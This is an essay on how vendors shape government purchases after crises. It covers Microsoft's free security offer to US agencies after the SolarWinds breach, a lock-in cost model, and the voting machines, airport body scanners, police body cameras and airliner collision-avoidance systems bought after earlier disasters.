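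*Corruption in the Times of Pandemia* (Gallego, Prem and Vargas, 2020) uses records from Colombia's online procurement system to compare how contracting changed after the pandemic began in municipalities that a machine-learning model rated at high or low risk of corruption. The high-risk municipalities turned more to discretionary, non-competitive contracts, and the average value of those contracts rose, especially for goods related to the crisis. This is a better design than counting convictions because it follows the same places before and after the shock. However, it measures only how municipalities bought and how much they spent per contract. The pattern is a warning sign but not proof of theft, since a badly run town may also use more no-bid contracts because it has too few staff to run a competition.

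Research on ordinary purchases suggests that freedom from strict rules can also help. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018), in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, studied public works in Italy. Buyers had to hold an open auction for contracts above a certain value, but could more easily choose which firms to invite for contracts below it. Contracts just above and just below the limit should otherwise be much alike, so differences between them probably come from the rule. Where buyers had more discretion, the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly, and outcomes such as completion time did not get worse and may have improved. The repeat winners seem at least as likely to have been chosen for good past work as out of favouritism.

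A later study, *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio, Mocetti and colleagues, 2021), examined Italian municipal works from 2009 to 2013, a period in which a reform gave officials more discretion. After the reform, politically connected firms won a larger share of contracts, and the winning firms were less productive on average. Weaker purchasing agencies accounted for most of the change.

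*Public Procurement in Law and Practice* (2022), by Bosio, Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, uses data on procurement in 187 countries. Stricter laws were associated with better results only where the public sector had little capacity. The paper explains this with a model in which rules restrain bad officials but also stop good ones from using their judgement. These findings are correlations between countries, which differ in many other ways.

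If discretion works only when buyers have enough staff and expertise, emergency rules grant it at a bad time. FEMA had about a fifth of the buyers it needed. Andy Wood, who led the British PPE buying team, told the inquiry that he had no expertise in PPE. In Scotland, by contrast, most of the national procurement team had worked in the health service for 15 or 20 years. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also made direct awards, but they expanded their existing procurement bodies to meet demand, and none created a high-priority lane. They were buying for far fewer people, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

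### Choosing a seller and choosing a product

All of these statistical studies cover spending that governments had already decided on. They measure which firm won the contract, whether anyone committed a crime, or how well the work went. None tests whether officials would have been wiser to buy something else, which is what matters for capture of the response.

The high-priority lane affected which firms sold PPE to the government, and it may also have raised prices and reduced quality, but it had little to do with the decision to buy PPE. Hospitals needed masks and gowns whoever supplied them. If no firm had been selling them, the government would have had them made, and it did recruit British manufacturers to make them. The lane was unfair to other sellers, but it isn't an example of sellers capturing the response.

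Sellers probably had a small influence on what officials bought. Officials told caseworkers to encourage offers of any type of PPE a supplier could find. They also accepted respirator masks with ear loops, although the specification called for head straps, which the NHS preferred. The official who approved one batch later admitted that the approval was a mistake. O'Farrell did not think the decision irrational, since the masks met the relevant safety standard, but in that case officials adjusted the requirement to suit the product on offer.

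Sellers may have had more influence over quantity. Hallett found that buying teams could not easily see how much stock the NHS held or how fast hospitals were using it. Wood's team had instructions to buy as much as possible "because people were dying". Officials who do not know how much they need have little reason to turn down a large offer, and this probably contributed to the waste.

Poor records make such influence hard to trace. The National Audit Office examined 20 contracts that looked risky and found that some lacked a full explanation of why officials had used emergency powers or chosen the supplier. The department missed the 30-day deadline for publishing a notice on 504 of its first 535 direct awards for PPE. Outsiders would often have found no published record of whether officials had identified a need before a firm offered to meet it.

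The April 2020 sorting rule also gave automatic high priority to donations. A firm that gives its product away can usually avoid a competition even when there is no emergency.

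## From free trial to long-term dependence

In 2021 Microsoft began giving US federal agencies free security software, so they could accept it without a competition or a sole-source contract. Staff called the programme the White House Offer because the company had made it in response to a request from President Biden's advisers. The request followed a breach in which hackers had exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product. By 2023, agencies that had declined the same software for years were paying for it.

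### The SolarWinds breach

SolarWinds is a Texas firm whose Orion program monitors computer networks. In 2019 Russian government hackers got into the firm's systems and hid malicious code in an Orion update, which customers then installed. Nextgov reported in *Security Specialists* (2022) that the attack affected nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies.

Orion only got the hackers inside a network. To reach email stored in Microsoft's cloud, they often abused Active Directory Federation Services, a Microsoft program that lets employees log in once to use all their programs. It confirms each user's identity by issuing a signed digital token. Anyone who steals the signing key can forge tokens and pose as any user, leaving little trace. The security firm CyberArk described this technique in 2017 and called it Golden SAML.

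By then a Microsoft engineer, Andrew Harris, had warned colleagues about the flaw, according to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom. Harris proposed telling customers to switch off the single login until Microsoft had a permanent fix. He said a product manager objected that a warning would alert attackers and that the change could hurt the company's chances of winning a huge Pentagon contract. After the breach, Microsoft gave customers the advice Harris had proposed three years earlier. Harris now works for a competitor, but three former colleagues remembered his complaints, and Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings.

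Microsoft argued in its defence that hackers could forge tokens only after breaking into a customer's own server. Its president, Brad Smith, told senators that the hackers had used the technique in just 15% of the 60 cases the company had identified by then. The flaw therefore explains how some of the intruders gained such wide access once they were inside.

### A free trial that few agencies used

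The breach also showed that many agencies could see little of what the hackers had done. Most of the detail available depended on the licence. Many federal employees had the G3 licence, while the best security tools came only with the more expensive G5. In written answers published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), Microsoft said that its basic service logged more than 400 types of event and kept the records for 90 days. The premium service, Advanced Audit, kept the main records for a year and added two types of event, which showed when somebody opened or sent an email. These were valuable to investigators trying to work out which emails a spy had read.

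At a hearing in February 2021, Representative Jim Langevin asked Smith whether Microsoft treated such security features as a profit centre. Smith replied that Microsoft was a for-profit company. In April Microsoft offered federal customers in its government cloud a free year of Advanced Audit.

Fewer agencies took up the free trial than Microsoft had hoped. Steve Faehl, who leads security for Microsoft's federal business, called this a "lesson learned" in a statement to ProPublica for its November 2024 investigation of the White House Offer. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, said customers often leave free software unused because installing it and retraining staff is a nuisance.

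### The White House Offer

In the spring of 2021 Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, asked Smith for something the president could announce at a summit on cyber security. The administration wanted Microsoft to add its advanced security tools to agencies' existing licences and to deliver its products with the safest settings on. A Microsoft executive told ProPublica that giving the tools away permanently was out of the question. Smith's team proposed a free period instead.

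The White House (2021) announced the companies' pledges on 25 August. Microsoft promised to invest $20 billion in security over five years and to provide $150 million in technical services to federal, state and local governments. It later explained that $50 million of the $150 million would help federal agencies replace old servers with cloud infrastructure, which Microsoft sells, so part of the gift prepared agencies to buy more from it. Other firms' pledges also suited their businesses. Amazon, for example, offered free login devices to customers of its cloud service.

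Under the White House Offer, agencies could use the G5 security tools free for up to a year, and Microsoft sent consultants to install them and train staff. One proposal gave the consultants government desks, phones and access to federal networks. The consultants solved the problem that had held back the logging trial.

G5's retail price was nearly 60% higher than G3's, and officials had resisted upgrading for years because they already paid other vendors for some of the same protection. One former sales leader described the summit as "a golden window that nobody could have foreseen". It was a policy window in Kingdon's sense, and Microsoft already had a finished product, a price list and a sales force that knew the customers.

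Former Microsoft salespeople said they expected agencies to keep the software once it was part of employees' daily work. Three of them said a vice president asked for forecasts of which Defense Department customers would start paying when the free period ended. Microsoft replied that every business makes forecasts. The salespeople also expected the upgrades to increase use of Azure, the company's cloud platform, which charges customers for the storage and computing power they use.

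The former salespeople said all the Defense Department customers that accepted the offer, including every branch of the military, moved to paid G5 licences in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies did the same. Microsoft's staff also advised agencies to cancel competing security products, since G5 now covered the same work. Sondhi said an upgrade could typically displace half a dozen vendors or more.

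Much of this account comes from eight former employees, most of them anonymous. Sondhi now works for Trellix, a rival that says it lost federal business. Their descriptions of the company's motives therefore need some caution, but neither side disputes that the consultants were free of charge or that the Defense Department later paid.

### Microsoft's defence and the lawyers' objections

Faehl said Microsoft's only aim was to meet an urgent government request while hostile states were attacking agencies. The company spent heavily with no guarantee of renewals, and agencies could choose other vendors. He argued that a single suite closes the gaps between separate products, and that customers kept it because it worked well. John Sherman, then the Defense Department's chief information officer, said officials knew it worked. The department said it had tested several vendors' products but would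 not say which, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the comparison was.

Microsoft at first also told ProPublica that the White House had reviewed the offer for antitrust concerns and made sure it was proper. Tim Wu, who advised Biden on competition, remembered only a short, informal call with Smith. He said he had made it clear that the White House could not approve such a deal, which was a matter for the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A Microsoft spokesperson then said Faehl had been misinformed and that the company had never asked for formal approval. By either account, no antitrust authority approved the offer beforehand.

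Federal agencies may accept free services if the donor agrees in writing not to be paid for them. Microsoft said it had such agreements for the consultants, but it treated the software as a 100% discount on existing contracts.

Eve Lyon, a former government procurement lawyer, thought the agreements might make the consulting legal but did not make it right. Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University objected that the free services let agencies avoid a competition at first and tied them to Microsoft in later ones. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, argued that the offer might break the rule against accepting gratuities from firms seeking government business. He compared it to a car maker lending an agency a fleet for a year, hoping to sell it the cars. He conceded that he knew of no case that had applied the rule this way. Christopher Sagers, an antitrust scholar, thought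 Microsoft might have unlawfully excluded its competitors, which the company denies.

These opinions are not rulings. The FTC opened a wider investigation of Microsoft late in the Biden administration. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that the agency was still asking competitors how Microsoft bundles security software with Windows and Office.

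### When a buyer renews

Lock-in, the state in which leaving a supplier costs more than staying, can be written as an inequality. A buyer with *n* users paid *p*₀ per user per year for its old licence. The new one costs *p*₁, the buyer plans *T* years ahead, and going back would cost a one-off sum *L*. If the buyer cares only about money, it renews when

*n* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *T* < *L*

The imaginary town with the sirens made this comparison when it kept its control software.

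Suppose an agency has 10,000 users. Its old licence cost 100 per user a year and the new one costs 160, roughly the gap between G3 and G5. Over the agency's three-year planning period, keeping the new licence would cost an extra 10,000 × 60 × 3 = 1.8 million. Leaving would cost 2 million, so the agency renews.

Before the trial, the same agency valued the extra features at only 1 million over three years and declined to pay 1.8 million for them. Its opinion of the software may not have changed, but the trial added 2 million to the cost of declining.

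The length of the plan makes a large difference. Over five years, the extra price would be 3 million. For an agency that still valued the features at 200,000 a year, renewing would save at least 1 million only if leaving cost 3 million or more.

The yearly figure is lower here because it is the same total of 1 million divided over five years, assuming newer tools overtake the features after three. With a leaving cost of 2 million, the agency would only break even.

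A short plan also leaves out later renewals. An agency that always looks three years ahead makes the same calculation at each renewal, so it keeps renewing. After six years it has paid 3.6 million extra to avoid a one-time cost of 2 million.

If the new licence lets the agency cancel other vendors' tools that cost *r* per user per year, the extra cost falls to *n* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀ − *r*) × *T*. The table keeps the other figures the same and assigns no value to the features themselves.

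| Rival tools cancelled, per user per year | Extra price over three years | Highest new price at which the agency renews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 million | about 167 |
| 30 | 0.9 million | about 197 |
| 60 | 0 | about 227 |

With savings of 30, the agency would renew even if leaving cost only 1 million, and Microsoft could raise its price further before losing the customer. But the savings also weaken the claim that lock-in explains the renewal. At an extra price of 0.9 million, an agency that valued the features at 1 million would have gained by upgrading before the trial. It may have held back only because replacing the rival tools was so much work, in which case the free consultants helped it get a better deal. To tell lock-in from a good bargain, an investigator therefore needs to know what each agency was paying other vendors. Cancelling those tools also makes leaving more expensive,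 because the agency would have to buy and install them again.

Andrew Grotto's *What to Make of Microsoft's Year in Cybersecurity* (2022) lists staff time, training, lost productivity and the risk that the change goes wrong as costs of leaving. Grotto, a Stanford researcher and former White House cyber security official, told Nextgov that agencies also faced political pressure. Officials would have looked reckless if they had refused free protection after a breach, and worse if they had cancelled it a year later. No budget includes this pressure, but it may have mattered as much as the costs of leaving.

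### A remedy from the firm whose product failed

Vendors who sell after a disaster usually had no part in causing it. Microsoft, however, gained customers for its security business after its own product had helped the hackers. AI developers that sell protection against AI are in a similar position.

SolarWinds fared worse than Microsoft. Grotto reports that it had nearly $40 million in expenses from the incident and that its share price fell more than 40% in a year, while Microsoft's rose more than 40%. Many things affect share prices, and most SolarWinds customers stayed too. But they could switch Orion off, while an agency that runs on Windows and Office cannot easily do without Microsoft.

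Turning to the firm that failed made sense because only Microsoft could change what its own servers recorded. For the same reason, no competitor could hold down the price of those records. Grotto argues that a vendor in this position has a strong incentive to sell a weaker basic version and charge more for a safer one. After SolarWinds, Microsoft built an efficient way to detect the effects of forged tokens and included it in Sentinel, a paid product. Senator Ron Wyden called it "cyber pork" to pay more to the firms that had sold the insecure products.

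Microsoft later showed that it could permanently provide part of the remedy for free. CIO Dive reports that the company made enhanced logging free in July 2023, after lawmakers criticised it for charging extra. The following year, according to SC Media, it extended the fuller logs to all federal civilian agencies regardless of licence and doubled the standard storage period to 180 days. Langevin had argued for something similar in February 2021.

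The G5 suite changed the government's response. Without it, officials would probably have pressed for those logs sooner and kept more of their other vendors. Lawmakers and the government's own cyber security agency had complained about the logs, and the White House had asked for the whole suite, so Microsoft did not invent the problem or persuade the government to want its tools. But the company did set the terms, turning a request for permanent protection into a free trial followed by a bill. It is unknown whether officials would have chosen the suite in an open comparison, so the evidence only partly supports the case for capture.

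### Better security, fewer suppliers

The strongest evidence that the premium tools were useful comes from the State Department, which had a G5 licence. In June 2023 it noticed suspicious activity in its email. ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* explains that records of who had opened emails set off an alarm the department had written itself, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". This was one of the two types of event the basic service left out. The alarm exposed Chinese hackers who had reached the email of senior American officials.

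The hackers had exploited security lapses at Microsoft, and a federal review board blamed the company for a "cascade" of avoidable errors. The premium logs had caught an intrusion into Microsoft's own service. They were useful, but every civilian agency later received them without a G5 licence, so they do little to justify the cost of the full suite.

But relying on one supplier also carries a risk. If a firm's security tools share weaknesses with the software they protect, one flaw can defeat both, which Grotto calls correlated risk. Security researchers gave a related warning in 2003, comparing widespread use of the same software to planting a single crop. Microsoft has about 85% of the federal market for office software, according to a study that a consultancy prepared for Google and a trade association. Google competes with Microsoft, but even if the share were much lower, a single flaw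 could affect most agencies.

Faehl rejects the idea that customers are less safe because they use Windows, Azure or Office. Using more suppliers also has risks, because each one gives attackers another possible way in, and the 2020 breach began at a smaller specialist firm. An agency could reduce the risks of relying on one supplier and of using many by keeping its main supplier and buying its monitoring tools from another company. The advice to cancel rival products made that arrangement less likely.

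In his last week in office, President Biden signed an order giving the White House budget office three years to issue guidance on the risks that "concentration of IT vendors and services" posed to agencies' essential work (Federal Register, 2025). ProPublica read this as a veiled reference to Microsoft. In June 2025 President Trump replaced that part of the order with text that does not mention concentration (White House, *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) suggested that the administration may have wanted to give agencies more discretion. Agencies had that discretion in 2021, when each decided separately whether to accept the free year.

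Microsoft has since made similar offers without a breach to prompt them. In September 2025 the GSA, the agency that negotiates federal purchases, announced that Microsoft would supply its AI assistant, Copilot, free for up to 12 months to customers with G5 licences. Agencies that had upgraded after SolarWinds therefore qualified. The deal also included discounts for up to 36 months on some products, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft offers major discounts to government customers in latest ‘OneGov’ deal* (2025). These discounts could save agencies a good deal of money, but an agency that plans only for the discount period will overlook the later price.

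Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reports that Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), is concerned that Microsoft makes it too hard for customers to switch. On 16 October 2026 the CMA (2026) proposed giving the company "strategic market status" in business software, a designation under a 2024 law on digital markets. The CMA has until 13 February 2027 to make a final decision.

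## Whether products bought after a crisis solved the problem

The alarm that exposed hackers in the State Department's email relied on records that Microsoft charged extra for at the time, so a product offered after a breach can work. But one case is weak evidence about such purchases in general. Researchers or auditors have studied the results of four other American responses more closely: new voting machines after the 2000 presidential election, airport body scanners after an attempted bombing in 2009, police body cameras after a shooting in 2014, and collision-avoidance equipment for airliners after a crash in 1986.

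### Voting machines after the 2000 election

The 2000 US presidential election was decided in Florida, where George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes. Many Florida counties used punch cards, on which voters pushed out a small pre-cut rectangle, the chad, beside a candidate's name. Some chads stayed partly attached, and the counting machines missed those votes.

Saltman, a government computer scientist, had identified the fault twelve years earlier. His *Accuracy, Integrity, and Security in Computerized Vote-Tallying* (1988) advised officials to stop using pre-cut cards because a recount generally could not reproduce the first count exactly. He pointed to a spring-loaded stylus that made clean holes in ordinary cards, which would have required changes to the ballot holder but not a new voting system. He also warned about direct recording electronic machines, which store the choices voters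 make by pressing a button or touching a screen. These machines produced no ballots, so nobody could recount the votes independently of the machine.

Researchers set up the Caltech/MIT Voting Technology Project in December 2000. Seven months later they recommended optical scanners, which read marks on paper ballots. *Optical Scanning Best for Voting* reports their finding that punch cards and electronic machines had the highest error rates in the previous four presidential elections.

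In October 2002, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act, which provided over $3 billion to improve elections. Most of the money went to new voting machines. States could have adapted their old equipment, but every state with punch cards or lever machines accepted federal money to replace it.

The Act also required every polling place to have a machine that disabled voters could use alone and in secret. *What Hath HAVA Wrought?* (Stewart, 2011) traces this rule to Senator Christopher Dodd, whose sister was blind. It met a real need, but that need had played little part in the Florida dispute. The rule meant buying at least one electronic machine per precinct, and many officials, including some in places that had long used paper ballots, bought them for all voters to avoid running two systems.

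Stewart, a political scientist at MIT, uses the garbage can model to explain how such provisions got into the Help America Vote Act. Another such provision came from Senator Christopher Bond, who alleged fraud in the 2000 election in St. Louis and insisted that some first-time voters show identification. Federal investigators brought no fraud charges there and found that the city's election board had improperly removed voters from its lists.

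To judge the new machines, researchers use the residual vote rate, the share of voters whose ballots record no valid vote for a given office:

residual vote rate = (turnout − votes counted) ÷ turnout

If 100,000 people turn out in a county and officials count 98,100 votes for president, the residual vote rate is 1.9%. Even a perfect machine would not bring the rate to zero, because some voters leave the choice blank on purpose. Ansolabehere and Stewart's *Residual Votes Attributable to Technology* puts that share at roughly 0.5% in presidential elections.

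*Residual Vote in the 2004 Election* (Stewart 2005) found that the residual vote rate fell from 1.9% in 2000 to 1.1% in 2004 in the states with usable figures, which would mean about a million more votes counted nationwide. Stewart attributed half to two-thirds of the improvement to factors other than machines, including a closer contest and better voter education. Counties that kept their old equipment also improved, by 0.6 percentage points on average. Counties that had done badly in 2000 tended to improve most whether or not they bought new machines, as one would expect if bad luck had contributed to their 2000 results. After Stewart allowed for these factors, the gain from changing machines fell from 0.62 points to 0.22.

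His later study, which added the 2008 election, estimated the effect of replacing each old technology separately. Replacing punch cards cut the residual vote rate by 0.71 percentage points, which prevented about 303,000 lost votes in 2008. Replacing mechanical lever machines with optical scanners appeared to raise the rate by 0.27 points, or about 32,000 more lost votes. Congress had paid to remove both types, but the evidence from Florida was about punch cards.

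Electronic machines counted votes better than the early research had suggested. Before the Act they had lost about 2.5% of presidential votes, as many as punch cards, but counties that bought newer models did at least as well in 2004 as those that chose scanners. The lasting problem, which Saltman had described, was that the results could not be checked against paper. In a 2006 congressional race in Sarasota County, Florida, decided by 369 votes, electronic machines recorded no choice on about 18,000 ballots. Researchers mostly blamed a confusing screen layout, but they had no paper ballots to check. Florida's legislature ordered a return to paper the following year, so some counties bought two new systems within a decade.

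Other states followed more slowly. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, estimated that almost a quarter of Election Day voters in 2016 used machines without a paper record. By 2024, over 98% of election jurisdictions used paper ballots or machines that produced an auditable paper record, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2025). Louisiana has been slow to replace its paperless machines and still uses them statewide, according to Verified Voting's *Louisiana Audit Laws*.

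The Act therefore solved much of the punch-card problem but helped spread another. Officials could have gained the same benefit without the new problem by following the 2001 advice and buying scanners, with a separate accessible device for voters who needed one.

### Airport body scanners after December 2009

On 25 December 2009 a passenger flying from Amsterdam to Detroit tried to set off explosives hidden in his underwear. A metal detector could not have found them. Body scanners, which use radio waves or weak X-rays to show objects under clothing, were already on sale. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, had 40 of them at 19 airports.

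Two months before the attack, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) reviewed the more than $795 million the government had spent on checkpoint technology since 2002. GAO found that TSA had not yet assessed how a terrorist might evade the scanners. TSA also had trouble with an earlier device that blew air at passengers to detect traces of explosives, because it had put the device into airports without fully testing it there.

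After the attack, TSA raised its planned number of scanners from 878 to 1,800 and decided to use them as a main screening method where it could. It said the scanners had passed operational tests in late 2009 and performed as well as physical searches. In March 2010, GAO told Congress it was still unclear whether the scanners would have detected the Detroit bomb. GAO estimated that staffing the additional machines could cost up to $2.4 billion over their working life. DHS had not completed a cost-benefit analysis, according to Business Travel News' *GAO Cites DHS Rush To Roll Out Advanced Passenger Screening Systems*.

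The White House's own review put most of the blame on the failure to combine a warning from the bomber's father with other intelligence in time to keep him off the flight. He had also boarded in Amsterdam, where TSA does not screen passengers. More scanners at American airports would not have stopped him, though they could protect flights leaving those airports.

A GAO official told Congress that some airports had hardly used their scanners, Defense Daily reported, which limited whatever protection the machines offered. In 2012 Congress required scanners to display a generic outline instead of an image of the passenger's body. Rapiscan, which made the X-ray model, could not supply the software in time, so TSA withdrew all 250 of those machines by mid-2013 because of privacy rather than poor detection.

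Researchers from three universities later tested a second-hand machine of that model and reported in 2014 that it would probably catch an attacker who knew nothing about it. But someone who could practise on one could hide a gun against the side of the body, or plastic explosive moulded to the skin. GAO had found in 2009 that this sort of test was missing. The findings apply only to the withdrawn model, and the remaining scanners use a different technology.

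GAO's *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014) concluded that TSA needed more information before it bought the next generation of body scanners. Laboratory tests measured the machine alone, but detection at an airport also depends on the officer who searches a passenger after an alarm.

There were too few bombings before 2009 for a count to show whether the body scanners reduced them. The scanners can detect nonmetallic objects that metal detectors miss, and TSA was already buying them before the 2009 attack. In response to the attack, TSA more than doubled its order, although nobody had yet established how well the scanners worked against an attacker who had studied them.

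### Police body cameras after Ferguson

In August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed 18-year-old. Witnesses disagreed about what had happened, and no camera had recorded it. In December President Obama proposed a package that included police training and $75 million over three years to help police forces buy 50,000 body cameras. The Justice Department awarded the first grants, about $23 million, in September 2015. A federal survey found that by 2016 nearly half of American police agencies, and 80% of the largest, had acquired cameras.

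The Justice Department published its report on policing in Ferguson in March 2015, three months after the president proposed funding body cameras. It found that the city had pushed its police to raise money through fines, and that officers made unlawful stops and used excessive force, mostly against Black residents. Cameras could document a disputed stop, but they did not address the city's reliance on fines.

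The main evidence for body cameras at the time was an experiment that began in 2012 in Rialto, California, a city with a small police department. Researchers randomly chose the shifts on which officers wore cameras. Over a year, officers used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without them. Complaints fell by almost 90% from the year before. These results were encouraging but uncertain. If cameras had no effect, chance would divide 25 incidents at least that unevenly about one time in nine. The police chief also helped to run the study, and the fall in complaints was measured against the previous year, not against the shifts without cameras.

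The Lab @ DC, a research team in the Washington, D.C., government, designed a much larger trial with the city's police department. The city hoped that cameras would improve officers' conduct, provide evidence and strengthen relations with residents. The researchers randomly assigned 1,189 of 2,224 officers to wear cameras and the other 1,035 to go without, according to Gizmodo. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, in *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, registered their plan of analysis in advance, so they could not later pick whichever outcomes looked best.

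*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019) found no significant effect on use of force, complaints, other police activity or court outcomes. It describes the effects as "very small and statistically insignificant". The cameras may still have had some effect, but the trial included so many officers that it would probably have detected one as large as the one reported in Rialto.

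The study's design may have hidden some of the cameras' benefit, because officers without cameras often worked beside colleagues who had them, and both groups may have behaved better. Washington's police had already reformed their rules on force under an agreement with the Justice Department, which left less to improve. Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations* quotes the researchers' caution that their conclusion applies particularly "in contexts similar to Washington, D.C."

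Other trials did find effects. In Las Vegas, researchers randomly assigned cameras among about 400 officers who had volunteered, and those who wore them received fewer complaints and filed fewer reports of using force. A 2020 Campbell Collaboration review of 30 studies found that officers with cameras received about 17% fewer complaints, but it found no clear effect on force. The drop in complaints could mean that officers behaved better, or that people were less willing to complain once they knew a recording existed. University of Chicago researchers estimated in 2021 that cameras were worth about five times their cost, but their estimate included the benefits of a reduction in force, which the Campbell review did not clearly find.

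Police forces bought body cameras after one small trial suggested dramatic benefits, but the average benefits have been modest. By 2017 Axon, the leading vendor, was offering every American officer a free camera for a year, much as Microsoft had offered agencies free security software. The cameras provide the kind of recording that was missing in Ferguson, though its value to the public depends on who may see it. They are much better suited to recording disputed encounters than to reducing the use of force, which many supporters also wanted.

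### Collision avoidance after Cerritos

On 31 August 1986, a small private plane struck an Aeroméxico airliner over Cerritos, a Los Angeles suburb. The collision killed all 67 people on the two planes and 15 on the ground, according to Fox 5 DC's *A look back at a 1986 fatal plane crash*. The private plane had entered controlled airspace without permission. Neither crew appears to have seen the other in time, and the air traffic controller did not warn the airliner.

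The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, had already recommended the rapid development of low-cost collision avoidance systems in 1969, after mid-air collisions rose 46% in a single year, The Air Current reports. Engineers then spent years on designs that failed because the technology of the time was inadequate, according to NASA's account of the project.

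In 1981 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose a new approach, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It required the equipment to work in crowded skies, fit in with existing air traffic control, and need nothing on the ground. The agency paid for prototypes and had them tested in flight. By September 1986 it had spent more than $50 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), and three weeks after the accident its officials judged the system practical. They expected it to cost $50,000 to $100,000 per aircraft, or up to $300 million for the nation's airliners.

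TCAS sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically. The delay gives the distance, and repeated replies show how quickly the gap is closing. To a first approximation, the system then estimates the time left before the two aircraft meet:

time left = distance ÷ closing speed

Two jets six nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, or 0.2 nautical miles a second, would meet in 30 seconds. When the time left is short enough, TCAS II, the version of the collision avoidance system required on large airliners, tells the pilots to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry it, the two units coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends.

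GAO reported that the MITRE Corporation had estimated for the FAA how much TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, would reduce the risk of a near collision, defined as aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Piedmont Airlines flew about 2,000 hours of evaluation flights during the 1980s, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Congress ordered airlines to install TCAS in December 1987, and the FAA issued its rule in 1989. Congress then postponed the final deadline to the end of 1993.

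The Cerritos collision prompted the law requiring TCAS on airliners, but TCAS alone would probably not have prevented it. The system can tell a pilot whether to climb or descend only if the other aircraft reports its altitude, and the small plane's transponder did not. The FAA therefore also required altitude-reporting transponders near the busiest airports, after investigators had recommended their wider use.

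From 1994 until January 2025, no passenger jet in the United States crashed after a mid-air collision. The previous two such disasters, in San Diego in 1978 and at Cerritos in 1986, were eight years apart. If they had continued at random at that rate, about 3.9 would have been expected in 31 years (31 ÷ 8), and the chance of having none would have been about 2% (e^(−3.9)). Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the record, although two events give a poor estimate of a rate. We can't tell from this calculation how much of the improvement came from TCAS, because better radar, conflict alerts for controllers and the transponder rule also helped.

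Two accidents show the limits of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS instructed one crew to climb while a controller told them to descend. They followed the controller, the other crew descended as TCAS instructed, and 71 people died. Aviation authorities then made it clearer that pilots must follow TCAS over a controller. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's crew heard a traffic warning about 20 seconds beforehand, but TCAS doesn't instruct pilots to climb or descend so close to the ground, because doing so could cause a crash.

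TCAS also only partly fits the definition of a ready-made product. Engineers had developed it before the accident, but airlines were still flying it only experimentally. The FAA, not a vendor, had paid for much of the work and controlled the requirement. The case is therefore good evidence for having a tested system ready, but weaker evidence for choosing whatever is on the market. If Congress had required equipment after the San Diego collision, airlines might have had to buy a design that could not handle crowded skies.

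### When a ready answer works

The four cases differ on several points that officials could have checked before they bought anything.

| Purchase | Independent diagnosis | Tests | What government asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting machines | Supported dropping punch cards but warned against paperless machines | Election returns for earlier models | Accessible machines that warn voters of errors |
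| Body scanners | Put most of the blame on the use of intelligence | Comparison with physical searches, but no assessment of evasion | More machines |
| Body cameras | Came after the funding proposal | Mainly one small trial | 50,000 cameras |
| Collision avoidance | Called for such equipment 17 years before Cerritos | Prototype flights and risk studies | Timely warnings without equipment on the ground |

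An independent diagnosis helped when officials used all of it. Congress accepted the finding that punch cards lost votes, and the gain from removing them is the best-measured success in the voting case. But Congress let states ignore the advice about recounts, and many later had to pay for paper records. For scanners and cameras, the important problems diagnosed were largely ones the product could not fix, such as the failure to combine intelligence reports or a city's dependence on fines. Buyers can often detect this mismatch by asking whether the product would have changed the event itself, the question that led to the transponder rule after the Cerritos collision.

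Testing a product beforehand is useful only if the tests resemble the conditions in which people will use it. TSA had evidence that scanners matched physical searches, but attackers choose their methods to avoid detection. Rialto's body-camera trial was a real experiment in a working police force, but it was too small to justify a national programme. Trials of the collision-avoidance system TCAS on ordinary airline routes let engineers correct faults before every airliner had to carry it.

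Stating a requirement in terms of performance also helped, although it did not guarantee a good result. The voting law described functions and even called for a paper record that officials could audit by hand. But officials accepted a printout from the machine's own memory, which would repeat any mistake the machine had made in storing a vote. Requiring that somebody be able to recount the votes without relying on the machine would have ruled out paperless models. TSA's target of 1,800 scanners and the president's target of 50,000 cameras were what the UK government's guidance calls outputs, and an agency could reach either target without making anyone safer.

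Whether a product works may depend most on what caused the problem. A chad that stays attached to a ballot and two aircraft on converging paths are narrow physical problems, and neither adapts to the remedy. A terrorist, however, can study a scanner, and an attacker can keep a gun hidden from the software that Kansas bought for its schools. Body cameras depend on how officers respond to being filmed and on whether supervisors watch the recordings. Physical problems can also require training and clear rules, since TCAS failed to prevent the Überlingen collision because of how people responded to it.

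These conditions overlap too much to tell from the cases which of them led to success. Narrow physical problems are easier to diagnose, test and express as a performance requirement. The successful purchases also took longer. The deadline for airlines to install TCAS was seven years after Cerritos, while the president proposed the camera programme within four months of the shooting in Ferguson. More time might have improved the other purchases, or physical problems might simply tend to lead to long engineering programmes.

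### Why four cases cannot give a rate

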